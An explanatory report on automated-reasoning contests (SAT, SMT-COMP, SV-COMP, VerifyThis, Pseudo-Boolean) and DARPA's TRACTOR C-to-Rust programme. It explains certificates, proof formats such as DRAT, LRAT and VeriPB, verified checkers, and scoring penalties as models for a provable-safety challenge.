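# Verification Competitions and C-to-Rust Translation as Models for Provable-Safety Challenges

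## What are verification competitions, and why consider them as a model?

A verification competition is a public contest in automated reasoning. Organisers pose problems about logical formulas or computer programs, entrants submit tools or proofs, and other software usually checks the answers. The long-running contests are academic events held alongside conferences. Since 2025 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has run a related scheme, TRACTOR, which funds and scores tools that translate programs from C into the safer language Rust. C dates from the 1970s and still underlies much critical software. Any government that wanted to run a contest for provably secure software would have to score work that no judge has time to read, a problem the organisers of these schemes already know well.

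### Formulas, programs and assertions

The simplest problems concern variables that are either true or false. Take this formula:

(a or b) and (not a or b) and (a or not b)

The two variables have four possible combinations of values, and all three bracketed parts are true only when a and b are both true. If a fourth part, (not a or not b), is added, no combination makes all four true. A SAT (satisfiability) solver is a program that finds a combination that makes every part true or reports that none exists.

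An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver extends the idea to data such as numbers, arrays and bit-vectors (the fixed-length rows of bits on which a processor computes). For example, the conditions x > 0, y > x and x + y < 3 cannot all hold for whole numbers, because x must be at least 1 and y at least 2, which makes x + y at least 3. They can all hold for real numbers, such as x = 0.5 and y = 1.

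The kind of number matters in programs too, since a computer's integers run out. This C function is meant to strip the minus sign from a number:

```c
int magnitude(int x) {
  if (x < 0) x = -x;
  assert(x >= 0);
  return x;
}
```

The assertion is a condition that should hold every time execution reaches that line. A verifier is a tool that tries to prove or refute that a program has a stated property, here that the assertion never fails. With 32-bit integers, the assertion can fail for exactly one input. The smallest 32-bit integer is −2,147,483,648 and the largest is 2,147,483,647, so negating the smallest gives a number too large to represent. The C standard prescribes no result for that operation, which C programmers call undefined behaviour. In practice, the processor usually returns the same negative number.

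Many verifiers search for such an input by combining the program and the opposite of the assertion into a formula for an SMT solver, which may reduce it to a true/false formula for a SAT solver. Values that satisfy the formula give an input that violates the assertion. If no values satisfy it, no such input exists.

### Testing, proof and specification

Testing means running a program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. A million random inputs to the function above would have about one chance in 4,300 of including the bad one. A proof covers all inputs at once. For a repaired version that treats the smallest integer separately, a verifier can establish that the assertion holds for all other values without running the function.

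The proof shows that the program meets a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, so the proof's value depends on that specification. "The result is not negative" is a poor specification for this function, because a function that always returned 0 would meet it. A better one also requires the result to equal x or −x. A tool that checks the program against the weaker specification will not reveal that this requirement is missing.

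*TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) counts a translation as correct if it reproduces the compiled C program's observable behaviour on all the test inputs. The paper describes this notion of correctness as "empirical, test-based" and limited by what the tests cover, and does not claim logical equivalence. By contrast, the answer "true" in SV-COMP, the main contest for verifiers, is a claim about every possible run of the program.

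### Certificates and checkers

Solvers and verifiers are large programs with bugs. Their most important property is soundness, which means never accepting a false claim. According to Masaryk University's *Verification Witnesses, SV-COMP, and Test-Comp*, a set of lecture slides, only 6 of the 72 verifiers that entered SV-COMP's Overall category from 2018 to 2023 gave only valid results. Some of the invalid results may have been false alarms about correct programs, which don't violate soundness, but an unsupported "true" from a verifier is still weak evidence that a claim holds.

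Contest organisers therefore require each tool to output a certificate, which is evidence for its answer, and a program called a checker accepts or rejects it. For a satisfiable formula, the certificate is the list of values that satisfies it, which can be checked in a single pass through the formula. Finding those values can take far longer, because a formula with 300 variables has about 2 × 10^90 possible combinations. Solvers avoid trying most of them on practical problems, but no known method does so on every formula.

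When no combination works, there is no solution to show, so the certificate has to be a derivation. In the four-part formula, (a or b) and (not a or b) together imply b, whatever the value of a. The other two parts imply not b, which is a contradiction, so the formula has no solution. A checker only has to confirm that each step follows by a fixed rule. It doesn't need the solver's search strategy, so it can be a far simpler program. For hard formulas, the derivation can be very long, and even a simple checker may take a long time to run.

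The SAT Competition's organisers have built their main event on this asymmetry. The competition's *Competition Tracks* required every solver in the 2026 Main track to supply certificates for both kinds of answer. Its *Output Format* names the checkers that read the derivations. Their developers have formally verified these checkers, meaning that they have proved them correct. Such assurance can reduce performance. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) entered a version of its parallel solver Mallob that checked proofs in real time. It performed significantly worse than the institute's winning version, but it also contained different underlying solvers, so the checking may not explain the whole gap.

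This advantage is less certain for programs. In SV-COMP, the certificate is a witness, which contains either hints towards a proof or a path to an error. A tool called a validator confirms or refutes the witness, often by repeating part of the verification. Beyer and Strejček (2026) report in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* that the organisers cut the processor time for validating a claim of correctness from 15 minutes to 5. Many witnesses had evidently not been much easier to check than the original problem was to solve, and the organisers wanted to push developers towards ones that were.

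Proof assistants, such as Lean and Rocq, take the separation furthest. People or programs write the proofs, and a small core, the kernel, checks every step. A user who accepts the result still relies on a trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for an accepted proof to give the intended guarantee. It includes the kernel and the specification, and for running software usually the compiler and the hardware as well. It does not include the proof's author, because the kernel checks a proof in the same way whether it comes from a professor, a company or a language model. This is the main attraction for anyone planning a contest that AI systems will enter.

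### Memory safety in C and Rust

One property has drawn more government attention than most. Memory safety is the guarantee that a program never reads or writes memory it should not. C gives no such guarantee, and Wallach (2026), in *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, puts the share of reported vulnerabilities in critical systems that exploit memory-safety flaws in C or C++ at roughly 70%. A few lines are enough to produce one:

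```c
char name[8];
int admin = 0;
strcpy(name, input);
if (admin) unlock();
```

The third line copies the input into `name` until the input ends, even if it is longer than the eight bytes available. If the compiler has placed `admin` directly after `name` in memory, the surplus characters overwrite it, and any value other than zero opens the lock. This is a buffer overflow. The same copy in Rust looks like this:

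```rust
let mut name = [0u8; 8];
name[..input.len()].copy_from_slice(input);
```

Rust checks that the input fits in the array before copying anything. If the input is too long, the program stops with an error and the neighbouring variable keeps its value. The compiler rejects other mistakes before the program runs, such as using memory the program has already released. Programmers can exempt code from some of these checks by marking it as unsafe Rust, for example where Rust has to exchange data with C. A translation that consists mostly of unsafe Rust gains little safety.

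The guarantee is strong but narrow. In *IDEAS for TRACTOR*, Arvinte and Cornelius (2026) describe how their tool at Intel translated about 112,000 lines of C, a command-line program built on the libgit2 library, into Rust with no unsafe code. The Rust version compiled, which established memory safety for the translated code. Its help command worked, but other commands crashed immediately, and the researchers needed about eight hours with an AI coding assistant before the program passed its benchmark script.

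It can also be unclear what counts as a correct translation. Wallach, who manages TRACTOR, showed a C password checker with an overflow much like the one above and a Rust version by Google's Gemini model. The Rust version had no fixed-size buffer to overflow, and it exited quietly when the user supplied no password, a case the C program did not handle. The two programs therefore behave differently, which is the purpose of translating, and Wallach judged that the model had done the job perfectly. Old C code often has no specification apart from the code itself, including its bugs. DARPA also wants the Rust to be idiomatic, meaning that it should resemble what a skilled Rust programmer would write, which is even harder to define precisely.

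### The contests

The oldest of the series goes back to a SAT contest in Paderborn in 1991/92. Two more contests followed by 1996, according to *The SAT2002 Competition*, a preliminary report on the 2002 event. That event revived the idea with more than 30 solvers and 2,300 problems. In each of the contests for tools, organisers assemble a benchmark set, the tasks used for scoring, and run every tool on the same kind of machine with fixed limits on time and memory. SV-COMP 2026 had 36,402 tasks for C programs alone.

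| Scheme | Dates | What entrants submit | Who or what judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT competitions | First in 1991/92; revived in 2002 | A SAT solver | Checkers for the certificates, then running time |
| SMT-COMP | 21st edition in 2026 | An SMT solver | Comparison with known answers; other programs check some of the evidence |
| SV-COMP | First in 2012; 15th edition in 2026 | A verifier or a validator | Comparison with expected answers; validators check witnesses |
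| VerifyThis | Since 2011, yearly except 2020 | A specification, a program and a proof | People, for correctness, completeness and elegance |
| TRACTOR | Announced July 2024; started June 2025 | A tool that translates C into Rust | MIT Lincoln Laboratory, with tests and measures of safety, idiomaticity and speed |

Unlike the other academic events, VerifyThis sets problems in ordinary language and pseudocode (VerifyThis, 2026), so contestants have to write the specification as well as the program and the proof. This is why people judge the entries and why the event stays small. LMF (2026), a French computer science laboratory with two prize-winning teams, counted 24 teams at that year's event in Turin.

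Organisers have to decide what counts as an entrant's own work. A portfolio solver runs or chooses among several existing solvers, so it can win by using other people's ideas. *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)* (Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik, 2026) generally bars such entries outside the track for parallel machines. AI has raised the question again. The SAT Competition now has separate awards for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers and excludes them from the regular prizes, whereas VerifyThis contestants may use AI tools if they name them.

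Organisers think the competitions are worth the effort. Winterer and colleagues call public competitions a well-known means of stimulating progress in software tools, and Järvisalo, Le Berre and colleagues say in *The International SAT Solver Competitions* that theirs played a significant part in the rapid improvement of SAT solvers. The organisers know the competitions well, but they also have a stake in their success.

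### Contest or contract

TRACTOR is a contracted research programme with shared tests, not an open prize contest. DARPA promised public competitions along the way when it announced the programme in *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities Once and For All* (2024). But it chose the six main teams from written proposals, due in November 2024, before any team had a translator to score. Barrett-Wilt's *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (2025) reports that one of them, led by the University of Wisconsin–Madison, received $5 million. The contracts include deliverables and deadlines, and DARPA may drop teams that perform poorly. An outsider with a better tool cannot join midway, because the agency has already allocated the budget.

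Outsiders can still score their own systems because Lincoln Laboratory, which evaluates the teams and does not compete, publishes its test programs and scoring tools. During an evaluation, it also uses tests that the teams have not seen.

DARPA also runs prize contests. For its Lift Challenge, on drones that carry heavy loads, DARPA (2026) invited a first group of 72 teams to compete for $6.5 million. In the first two years of its Triage Challenge, on medical triage, DARPA let only self-funded teams win prize money. A prize attracts teams that officials would not have picked and pays only for results, but the entrants bear the cost of failure. A contract can support years of expensive work by people who could not otherwise afford it, but officials must choose those people early. The academic contests involve much smaller sums. In SV-COMP 2026, Huawei sponsored one demonstration category,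 with €3,000 for the winner.

A provable-safety challenge would be a contest in which entrants win by delivering software with machine-checkable evidence that it is safe. None of the five schemes fully fits that description. The SAT Competition has the strongest certificates, but its entrants never have to decide what a program should do. SV-COMP's tasks are programs, but the organisers supply the properties to be checked. VerifyThis contestants write full specifications, which people must then read. TRACTOR has government money and works on old C code, but it uses tests instead of proofs. The question is which of these features a government could combine, at a scale that matters for real software, while still publishing trustworthy scores.

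## How do SAT and SMT competitions check answers?

The SAT Competition can require a proof when a Main-track solver reports that a formula has no solution, because SAT researchers have agreed on proof formats that a small program can check. SMT researchers have no common format, so SMT-COMP's organisers still judge most answers by comparing them with known results and with other solvers' answers.

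### A complete proof in two lines

A SAT solver reads a formula as a list of clauses, each of which joins variables or their negations with "or". The four-part formula from the introduction, which has no solution, consists of these clauses:

1. a or b
2. a or not b
3. not a or b
4. not a or not b

The checker's basic tool is unit propagation. If all but one of the alternatives in a clause are false, the remaining one must be true. The checker applies that value to the other clauses and repeats the process until no new values follow or a clause becomes false.

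The proof here needs only two steps. The solver first adds the clause "a". To confirm it, the checker assumes that a is false. Clause 1 then forces b to be true, which makes clause 2 false, so a must be true. The solver next adds the empty clause, which no values can satisfy because it has no alternatives. Since a is true, clause 3 forces b to be true, which makes clause 4 false. The checker reached this contradiction without assuming anything, so the original formula has no solution.

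Competition files use numbers for variables, a minus sign for "not" and a 0 to end each clause. With a as 1 and b as 2, the whole proof is:

```
1 0
0
```

This is a clausal proof, a list of clauses that ends with the empty clause. It omits the reasoning above, so the checker has to reconstruct it.

### What a solver may add

The clause "a" passed a test called reverse unit propagation (RUP). To test a clause, the checker assumes that every alternative in it is false and then applies unit propagation. If this leads to a contradiction, the clause has the RUP property. Any solution of the formula must then also satisfy the clause, so adding it is safe.

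Most modern solvers learn a new clause each time their search reaches a dead end, and these clauses have the RUP property. SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* explains that a developer can therefore produce a proof by writing every learned clause to a file in order. Checking the proof takes more work, because each step may involve all the clauses so far. Iser and Schreiber (2025) note in their lecture course *Practical SAT Solving* that this work can grow with the square of the proof's length. Solvers regularly delete learned clauses to save memory, and if the proof records these deletions, the checker can delete them too. Deletion cannot produce a false contradiction, because removing clauses never makes a formula harder to satisfy.

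Some techniques add clauses that do not follow from the formula. For the formula "a or b", for example, a solver may add the clause "a", because if the formula has any solution, it has one in which a is true. This rules out the solution in which only b is true, but it does not change whether a solution exists, which is all that matters for this kind of proof.

The rule that permits such steps is called resolution asymmetric tautology (RAT). The solver picks one alternative in the new clause, called the pivot. For every existing clause that contains the pivot's negation, the checker combines the new clause with the rest of the existing one. Each combined clause must either have the RUP property or contain some variable together with its negation. In the example, no clause contains "not a", so the step is valid. If the formula also contained the clause "not a", the combined clause would be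 "a" alone. Assuming that a is false would then force b to be true without any contradiction, so the checker would reject the step. This would be correct, because the formula has a solution and adding "a" would leave it with none.

A RAT step can thus depend on the absence of a clause. Bryant, Battleman and Heule (2026) note in *Apply All, Prove Once* that deleting a clause can make a step valid that the checker would otherwise reject. The RAT rule also lets a solver introduce new variables as abbreviations, which can make some proofs much shorter. The DRAT format combines RAT steps with deletions, and a solver that writes RUP proofs already complies with it.

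### Hints for the checker

LRAT, a later format, numbers the clauses and lists the ones that the checker should use at each step. The same proof becomes:

```
5 1 0 1 2 0
6 0 5 3 4 0
```

In the first line, clause 5 is "a", and the numbers after the first 0 are hints pointing to clauses 1 and 2. In the second line, clause 6 is empty, and clauses 5, 3 and 4 lead to the contradiction. The checker follows the hints in order and rejects the proof if any hint fails. It never searches for the next clause to use, whereas in checking DRAT that search accounts for most of the work.

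The hints make the files larger, but according to Iser and Schreiber checking is often at least ten times faster. Hints save less time on RAT steps, because the checker still must check that the proof covers every clause containing the pivot's negation. *Orbitopal Fixing in SAT* (2026) reports times for proofs in a more general format, on formulas from the 2025 competition. The tool that processed the original proofs took 15 to 17 seconds on average, while the final check of the hinted versions took less than two.

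Hints also made it practical to verify the checkers. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) explains that a program that does no searching can be small enough to prove correct. Hints came from an earlier format called GRIT. LRAT extended them to RAT steps and came with a checker verified in the proof assistant ACL2, according to *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026).

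### How proofs became compulsory

When a solver only prints "unsatisfiable", its developers have little chance to notice a mistake. Bryant and colleagues recall that early developers found bugs well after releasing their solvers. The SAT Competition has required proofs in its tracks for unsatisfiable formulas since 2013, and it extended the requirement to all Main-track entrants in 2016.

The organisers used to accept resolution proofs, which spell out each combination of two clauses, but stopped because no recent entrant had wanted to provide one. Such proofs were complicated to produce and took up too much space. In 2014 a few clausal proofs were still too large for the 100 GB of local storage, and the organisers introduced a binary version of DRAT that takes up about a third of the space.

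Bryant and colleagues say that solvers have since become noticeably more reliable and that entrants now rarely report a wrong result, even on new formulas. This is the judgement of experienced insiders (Heule helped to organise the 2025 competition) rather than a measured effect, and solvers may have improved for other reasons too. It is plausible that proof checking helped, because a bug that leads to a false claim of unsatisfiability will normally also produce a proof that fails the check, so the developer learns of it at once.

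### What "verified" covers

SAT Competition entrants in 2026 could choose between several routes to a verified checker. The main ones were DPR, GRAT and VeriPB, each with two stages. In the DPR route, an unverified program called dpr-trim adds hints to the solver's proof, and a verified checker called cake_lpr then checks the result. The first program can be unverified because its mistakes do not lead to a false verdict. If it supplies bad hints, the verified checker rejects the proof, and the entrant loses a result that may have been correct. The verified stage matters because unverified checkers can accept proofs of false claims, as Philipp found with three of them, including the widely used drat-trim.

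VeriPB works with inequalities instead of clauses. If true counts as 1 and false as 0, the clause "x or not y or z" becomes x + (1 − y) + z ≥ 1. Inequalities are better for counting. Suppose that three pigeons have to fit into two holes, with at most one in each. For one of the holes, let p, q and r be 1 if the first, second or third pigeon is in it. The formula forbids each pair:

p + q ≤ 1, p + r ≤ 1, q + r ≤ 1

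Adding these gives 2p + 2q + 2r ≤ 3. Since p + q + r is a whole number, dividing by 2 and rounding down gives p + q + r ≤ 1. The two holes together can hold at most two pigeons, but all three need a place. Similar proofs exist for any number of pigeons, and their length grows polynomially, whereas the length of resolution proofs grows exponentially. *PBLean* (2026) cites this exponential growth, proved by Haken, as part of the motivation for VeriPB's format.

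Anders, Bogaerts and colleagues (2026), who develop the VeriPB format, advise in *Documentation of VeriPB and CakePB for the SAT Competition 2026* that a solver gains nothing from it if DRAT can capture the solver's reasoning efficiently. The format is useful for solvers that count, solve systems of equations by Gaussian elimination or exploit symmetries in a problem.

According to the same document, the developers of CakePB, the verified checker for VeriPB's output, have proved that if it prints "s VERIFIED UNSAT", then the input file is a well-formed formula in DIMACS, the competition's standard format, with no solution. The theorem covers the code that reads the file and the translation from clauses into inequalities. It applies to the machine code that the processor runs, so users do not have to trust a compiler. Anders and colleagues report that cake_lpr has an essentially identical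 theorem. Lammich's *Fast and Verified UNSAT Certificate Checking* describes an LRAT checker verified down to LLVM code, a compiler's intermediate language, so its users still have to trust the last stage of compilation.

Several things remain in the trusted base. The theorem assumes that the processor and operating system behave as the developers' model describes. It also depends on the proof assistant, HOL4, whose kernel could have a flaw, and on correct definitions of DIMACS and satisfiability. The theorem does not cover whether the formula correctly represents the original problem. If an engineer translates a circuit into clauses incorrectly, the checker will confirm a fact about the wrong circuit.

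The guarantee also covers only the proofs that CakePB accepts. CakePB may run out of memory, and a checker that rejected every proof would satisfy the same condition. Philipp notes that the specification of an LRAT checker would likewise permit a hidden trigger that makes the checker reject valid proofs. In a contest, such a backdoor could lose an entrant points, but it could never make a false claim count as proved.

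### Scores, time limits and the price of checking

The SAT Competition ranks solvers by a score called PAR-2, in which lower is better. The SAT Competition rules for 2026 add up the time a solver takes on the formulas it solves and charge twice the time limit for each one it does not. With the Main track's limit of 5,000 seconds, a solver that needs 100 seconds for one formula and 4,000 for another and fails on a third has a score of:

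100 + 4,000 + 2 × 5,000 = 14,100

A slow solver that takes 4,900 seconds on each of the three formulas scores 14,700, so it ranks lower despite solving more formulas. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar case among parallel solvers on satisfiable formulas, where the first-place solver solved 171 and the third-place solver solved 172.

Unsolved formulas usually affect a solver's PAR-2 score far more than speed does. The slides give PAR-2 as an average per formula, and the 2025 Main-track winner scored 2,264.73 seconds after solving 327 of 400. The 73 unsolved formulas account for 1,825 of those seconds, or about four-fifths.

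If a solver claims that a formula is unsatisfiable but the checker does not finish in time, the formula counts as unsolved. In 2025, the organisers allowed 45,000 seconds for the checking tools and 5,000 for the solver. A solver is disqualified if it gives an incorrect solution or claims that a formula with a known solution has none.

Solvers' scores don't include checking time, so developers have little reason to make proofs easy to check as long as checking stays within the time limit. Codel and colleagues report that checking takes roughly as long as solving, although checking LRAT proofs is much faster. They asked participants whether a future track should combine the two times. Proofs can have hundreds of millions of steps. In 2025, after the competition moved from machines with 128 GB of memory to machines with about 30 GB, some runs crashed because the checking tools ran short of memory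 on large proofs.

Much larger proofs exist outside the competition. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a verified checker that handled a 200-terabyte proof, then the largest available. The proof settled a question about colouring whole numbers with two colours. Verified checkers have also become faster. Philipp's LRAT checker, written by AI agents, ran as fast as the fastest unverified checker on proofs of up to 4.6 GB, and was about eight times as fast as cake_lpr on a set of smaller proofs. The comparison with cake_lpr isn't quite even, because Philipp's checker relies on the ordinary Rust compiler, while cake_lpr's guarantee extends to its machine code.

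Requiring every solver to produce proofs could discourage new solving techniques, since someone may invent one before anyone knows how to certify it. The SAT Competition has an Experimental track for solvers that use such techniques, but they win an award only if they outperform one of the Main track's top three. The Parallel track requires solutions for satisfiable formulas but no proofs for unsatisfiable ones, even though parallel solvers are the hardest to trust.

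### Checking while the solver runs

A parallel solver runs many search processes at once that exchange useful clauses. *Trusted Scalable SAT w/ on-the-fly LRAT* (Schreiber, 2024) warns that these systems depend on more software than sequential solvers, take more resources to test, and can give a wrong answer if a single bit flips in a shared clause. DRAT proofs also scale badly for parallel solvers, because a clause from one process may depend on clauses from many others.

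One way to avoid this problem is to check each step as the solver produces it. This first became practical for single solvers. For *Happy Ending* (2024), a computer-assisted proof in geometry, the solver CaDiCaL sent its LRAT proof straight to the checker cake_lpr, which added little running time and removed the need to store the proof. In the distributed version, each search process has its own checker. When a process shares a clause, its checker attaches a fingerprint to show that it has confirmed the clause, and the other checkers test the fingerprint instead of repeating the derivation.

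These distributed checkers were themselves unverified until 2026, when SAtRes, the KIT group that develops the parallel solver Mallob, announced the first formally verified version in *FMCAD'26* (2026). It takes less than 20% more time than unverified real-time checking, a figure that excludes the overhead of real-time checking itself. In *TACAS'26* (2026), the group reports an overhead of about 33% over unchecked solving for a related system that solves a series of changing formulas on up to 1,216 processor cores. The two figures cannot simply be combined because they come from different systems, but both are small compared with a conventional check that takes as long as the original search.

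Real-time checking leaves a contest without a stored proof file that anyone who doubts a result could check years later with a program of their choice. An outsider has to trust that the organisers ran the right checker, or repeat the whole computation. The same group has also developed PalRUP, a format in which parallel solvers can write their proofs, and checkers can read them, in parallel. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) presents it as a way to make certified solving scale better.

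### A contest with and without proofs

Certificates are optional in the Pseudo-Boolean Competition. Its problems consist of inequalities over variables that are 0 or 1, and in many of them the solver must also find the best solution. Without a certificate, it is hard to check a solver's claim that no solution exists or that none is better than the one it found.

On *PB'26 competition WBO* (2026), the PB Competition's results site for one group of tracks, the organisers warn that a solver's claim that a problem has no solution, or that its solution is optimal, is not reliable. They check only that no other solver found a solution, or a better one, so a wrong claim goes unnoticed if no competitor finds a counterexample. In 2026 they also compared answers with a database of earlier results, which catches more mistakes but does not help with problems that no one has solved.

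The competition's two main tracks, one for decision problems and one for optimisation, have certified counterparts on the same problems, where VeriPB and CakePB check the proofs. The results in PB Competition's *Pseudo-Boolean Competition 2026* (2026) can therefore be used to estimate how many fewer problems solvers solve when they also write proofs. In the decision track, the best certified entry, a version of the solver RoundingSat, solved 392 of 492 problems with proofs and 393 without. The drop was larger for some other solvers. On the 585 optimisation problems, Exact solved 297 with proofs and 311 without.

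On the decision problems, the checkers confirmed 244 of the best RoundingSat version's 249 claims that no solution exists. The other five may still be true, because the organisers limited proofs to 100 GB and checking to five hours. Missing certificates did change the ranking on the certified optimisation track. If uncertified answers count, one RoundingSat version leads with 319 problems solved. Eleven of those answers had no accepted proof, so when only certified answers count, another version wins by 317 to 308.

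Local-PB won both main tracks but does not appear in the certified rankings. It solved 399 decision problems, seven more than the best proof-writing solver, and for 244 of them it answered that no solution exists. Those answers may well all be correct, but the organisers advise caution about results they could not check. Someone who needed an answer for a safety case might reasonably prefer the proof-writing solver.

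Storage was the main practical problem. Solvers wrote more than 5 TB of proofs, of which about 700 GB belonged to completed answers. The file server could not keep up with 16 solvers writing at once on each machine, so the organisers wrote a file system that compressed the proofs as they arrived. The file system used the resources of three of the 16 solvers on each machine.

### Why SMT proofs are harder

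An SMT solver combines a SAT solver with specialised procedures for numbers, arrays and other data. Take the three conditions from the introduction, x > 0, y > x and x + y < 3. To a SAT solver, they are three unrelated variables that can all be true. The contradiction comes from arithmetic, so a certificate has to include arithmetic steps. For whole numbers, a checker can first tighten the conditions:

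x ≥ 1, y − x ≥ 1, −x − y ≥ −2

Adding twice the first inequality to the other two cancels the variables and gives 0 ≥ 1, so the certificate needs little more than the multipliers 2, 1 and 1. But the tightening is valid only for whole numbers, and a checker that allowed it for real numbers would accept a false proof.

Each kind of data needs rules of this sort. Solvers also simplify a problem before they start, by rewriting expressions, replacing "there is some y" with a named function and choosing particular cases of statements about all values. A certificate has to justify these changes too, because otherwise it might refute a different problem from the one in the file. Solvers differ in how they do all this, so rules that suit one may not suit another.

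Even the SAT rules cannot all be used unchanged for SMT. Philipp's format excludes RAT because the rule is unsound when variables stand for conditions such as x < 0. That condition alone has solutions, but no clause contains the negation of x > 0, so RAT would let a solver add x > 0 and derive a contradiction.

Researchers have made progress on several proof formats. *Alethe* (2021) describes one intended for many solvers, with a notation close to their standard input language. Solvers may omit some detail, which makes proofs easier to produce but leaves gaps for the checker to fill. The best-known Alethe proof checker is Carcara, which *PICID* (2025) describes as mature but not formally verified. The proof assistant Isabelle can also rebuild Alethe proofs and check them in its kernel, while Rocq, another proof assistant, supports some of the rules.

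The solver cvc5 also has its own proof format, which closely follows its internal reasoning. *Lean-SMT* (2025) reports that the format has more than 662 rules, covering subjects from arithmetic to text strings. The paper's tool translates cvc5's proofs into Lean and supports about 200 of these rules, or 30%. A SAT proof, by comparison, needs only RUP, RAT and deletion steps.

Philipp shows that verified checking of SMT answers is possible within a limited area. Under human direction, AI agents modified the solver z3 to write certificates. They also built two verified checkers that handle most of these certificates, with a separate verified route for bit-vectors. The system certified all 3,726 queries that arose when a verifier called Verus checked 20 Rust packages. But the packages were the project's own, and Philipp had the certificate format designed around the queries that Verus produces,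 so the result doesn't show how well the system would do on SMT-COMP's much broader benchmark set. It does suggest that writing and verifying hundreds of rules, until now a major obstacle, may take much less labour.

### How SMT-COMP checks answers instead

The 2026 rules by Winterer and colleagues include five tracks, and none of them requires a proof that a formula has no solution.

| Track | What the solver outputs | How the organisers check it |
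|---|---|---|
| Single Query | Whether one formula has a solution | Comparison with the recorded answer, if there is one |
| Incremental | Answers to a series of related questions | Comparison with recorded answers |
| Parallel | As in Single Query, on a 128-processor machine | As in Single Query |
| Model-Validation | A solution | A program called Dolmen evaluates the formula |
| Unsat-Core | A set of conditions that already contradict one another | Other solvers vote |

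The Model-Validation track is the closest to the SAT Competition's checks, although a solution to an SMT problem may have to define whole functions, not just list values. Dolmen rejects a solution that does not satisfy the formula, which counts as an error. An incomplete solution scores no points but is not an error. The track was still experimental in 2026 for arrays, non-linear arithmetic and some other data, and the organisers had to propose new notation for the solutions.

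In the Unsat-Core track, the solver has to find a set of conditions in the problem that contradict each other, called a core. If a problem has ten conditions and three of them conflict, reporting those three earns seven points, one for each condition left out. To check the core, the organisers give the three conditions to solvers that made no errors in the corresponding part of the Single Query track. They accept the core if more of these solvers answer "unsatisfiable" than "satisfiable".

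A vote among solvers is weaker evidence than a proof, because solvers can make the same mistakes if they share code or misread the same part of the language standard. In Philipp's tests, two solvers, Boolector and Bitwuzla, misread the same construct and gave the same wrong answers.

### Errors and disagreements

Without proofs, SMT-COMP relies on heavy penalties for errors to make developers careful. Within a division, which covers related kinds of problems, the organisers rank solvers by fewest errors, then by most correct answers, then by time. A solver with 1,000 correct answers and one error therefore ranks below one with ten correct answers and no errors.

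For the overall ranking, the organisers square the fraction of problems a solver gets right in each division and multiply it by the base-10 logarithm of the number of problems in that division, so that large divisions count for more but do not dominate. In a division with 1,000 problems, a solver that gets 900 right and makes no errors earns 0.9² × 3 = 2.43 points. If it makes one or more errors, −2 replaces the squared fraction and the solver scores −6 points.

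The organisers chose this penalty as a compromise between reliability and innovation. Suppose a new solver would solve everything in a division unless it has a soundness bug, and the probability of a bug is p. In units of the division's weight, its expected score is (1 − p) − 2p, which is positive if p is less than one-third. Developers can therefore improve their expected score by entering a solver with a 30% chance of being unsound. That may be reasonable for a research contest meant to encourage new ideas, but a buyer of safety-critical software probably wouldn't accept that risk.

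These penalties all depend on a recorded correct answer, which some benchmark problems lack. For those problems, the organisers treat every answer as correct unless solvers disagree. If two solvers that made no errors on the problems with known answers give opposite answers in the Single Query track, the organisers remove the problem before computing the scores and report the disagreement separately. Neither solver gains or loses points on that problem, although one of them must be wrong. If all the solvers give the same wrong answer, the problem stays in and each of them earns a point.

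## How does SV-COMP reward correct answers and punish wrong ones?

Every SV-COMP task has an expected verdict, so the organisers can mark an answer wrong even if all the verifiers agree on it. A wrong answer loses 16 times as many points as a correct answer of the same kind gains. For most tasks, a verifier must also produce a witness, SV-COMP's form of certificate, and a validator must confirm it.

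### One task from start to finish

A task consists of a program, a property and the expected verdict. This program, shortened from Masaryk University's slides, reads a number n and then adds up n further inputs:

```c
unsigned char n = input();
if (n == 0) return 0;
unsigned char v = 0, s = 0;
unsigned int i = 0;
while (i < n) {
  v = input();
  s += v;
  ++i;
}
if (s < v) reach_error();
```

The property is that the program never calls `reach_error`, which it does if the sum `s` is smaller than the last number added. This can happen even though the numbers are non-negative, because `s` is a single byte, which counts up to 255 and then starts again from 0. If n is 2 and the inputs are 224 and 63, the sum is 287, which the byte stores as 31. Since 31 is less than 63, the program calls `reach_error`, and the expected verdict is False.

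Each verifier has 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory. A verifier that finds the error answers False and writes the input values to a witness file. A program called WitnessLint then checks that the file is well formed, and the organisers' scripts check that the type of witness matches the answer. Validators have 90 seconds each to confirm or refute the error. The verifier earns points for its correct answer only if the file passes the checks and at least one validator confirms the error.

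| Answer | Program satisfies the property | Program violates the property |
|---|---|---|
| True | +2 | −32 |
| False | −16 | +1 |
| Unknown, crash or timeout | 0 | 0 |

The organisers give more points for True than for False because they expect proving correctness to be harder than finding errors, according to SV-COMP's *Call for Participation*. In 2026 they tested C programs for six properties. Witnesses for some of these properties are still under development, so a verifier can sometimes earn points for True without one.

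| Property | Meaning | Does "True" need a confirmed witness? |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | The program never calls a given function | Yes, except in the categories for arrays, floating-point numbers, heap memory and concurrent programs |
| Memory safety | Every pointer access and every release of memory is valid, and the program never loses track of memory it has allocated | No |
| Memory cleanup | The program releases all its memory before it ends | No |
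| No overflow | No operation on signed integers gives a result outside the range of its type | Yes, except for concurrent programs |
| No data race | Threads never access the same memory at the same time if one of them is writing, unless the accesses are atomic | No |
| Termination | Every run ends | No |

### When answering pays

Suppose that a verifier's developers believe that an answer of True is right with probability p. Leaving witnesses aside, its expected score is:

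2p − 32(1 − p)

If p is the probability that an answer is correct, the expected score for True, 2p − 32(1 − p), is positive only when p is greater than 16/17, or about 94%. The expected score for False, p − 16(1 − p), gives the same threshold. Below it, a verifier does better to answer Unknown. The *Call for Participation* states a more modest aim, that a tool answering at random should end up with a negative total.

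The same calculation lets an organiser choose a penalty. If a correct answer earns r points and answering should pay only above a confidence of t, the penalty must be:

r · t / (1 − t)

With a reward of 2 points, a 99% threshold requires a penalty of 198 points, and a 99.9% threshold requires 1,998, enough for one wrong proof to cancel out 999 correct ones.

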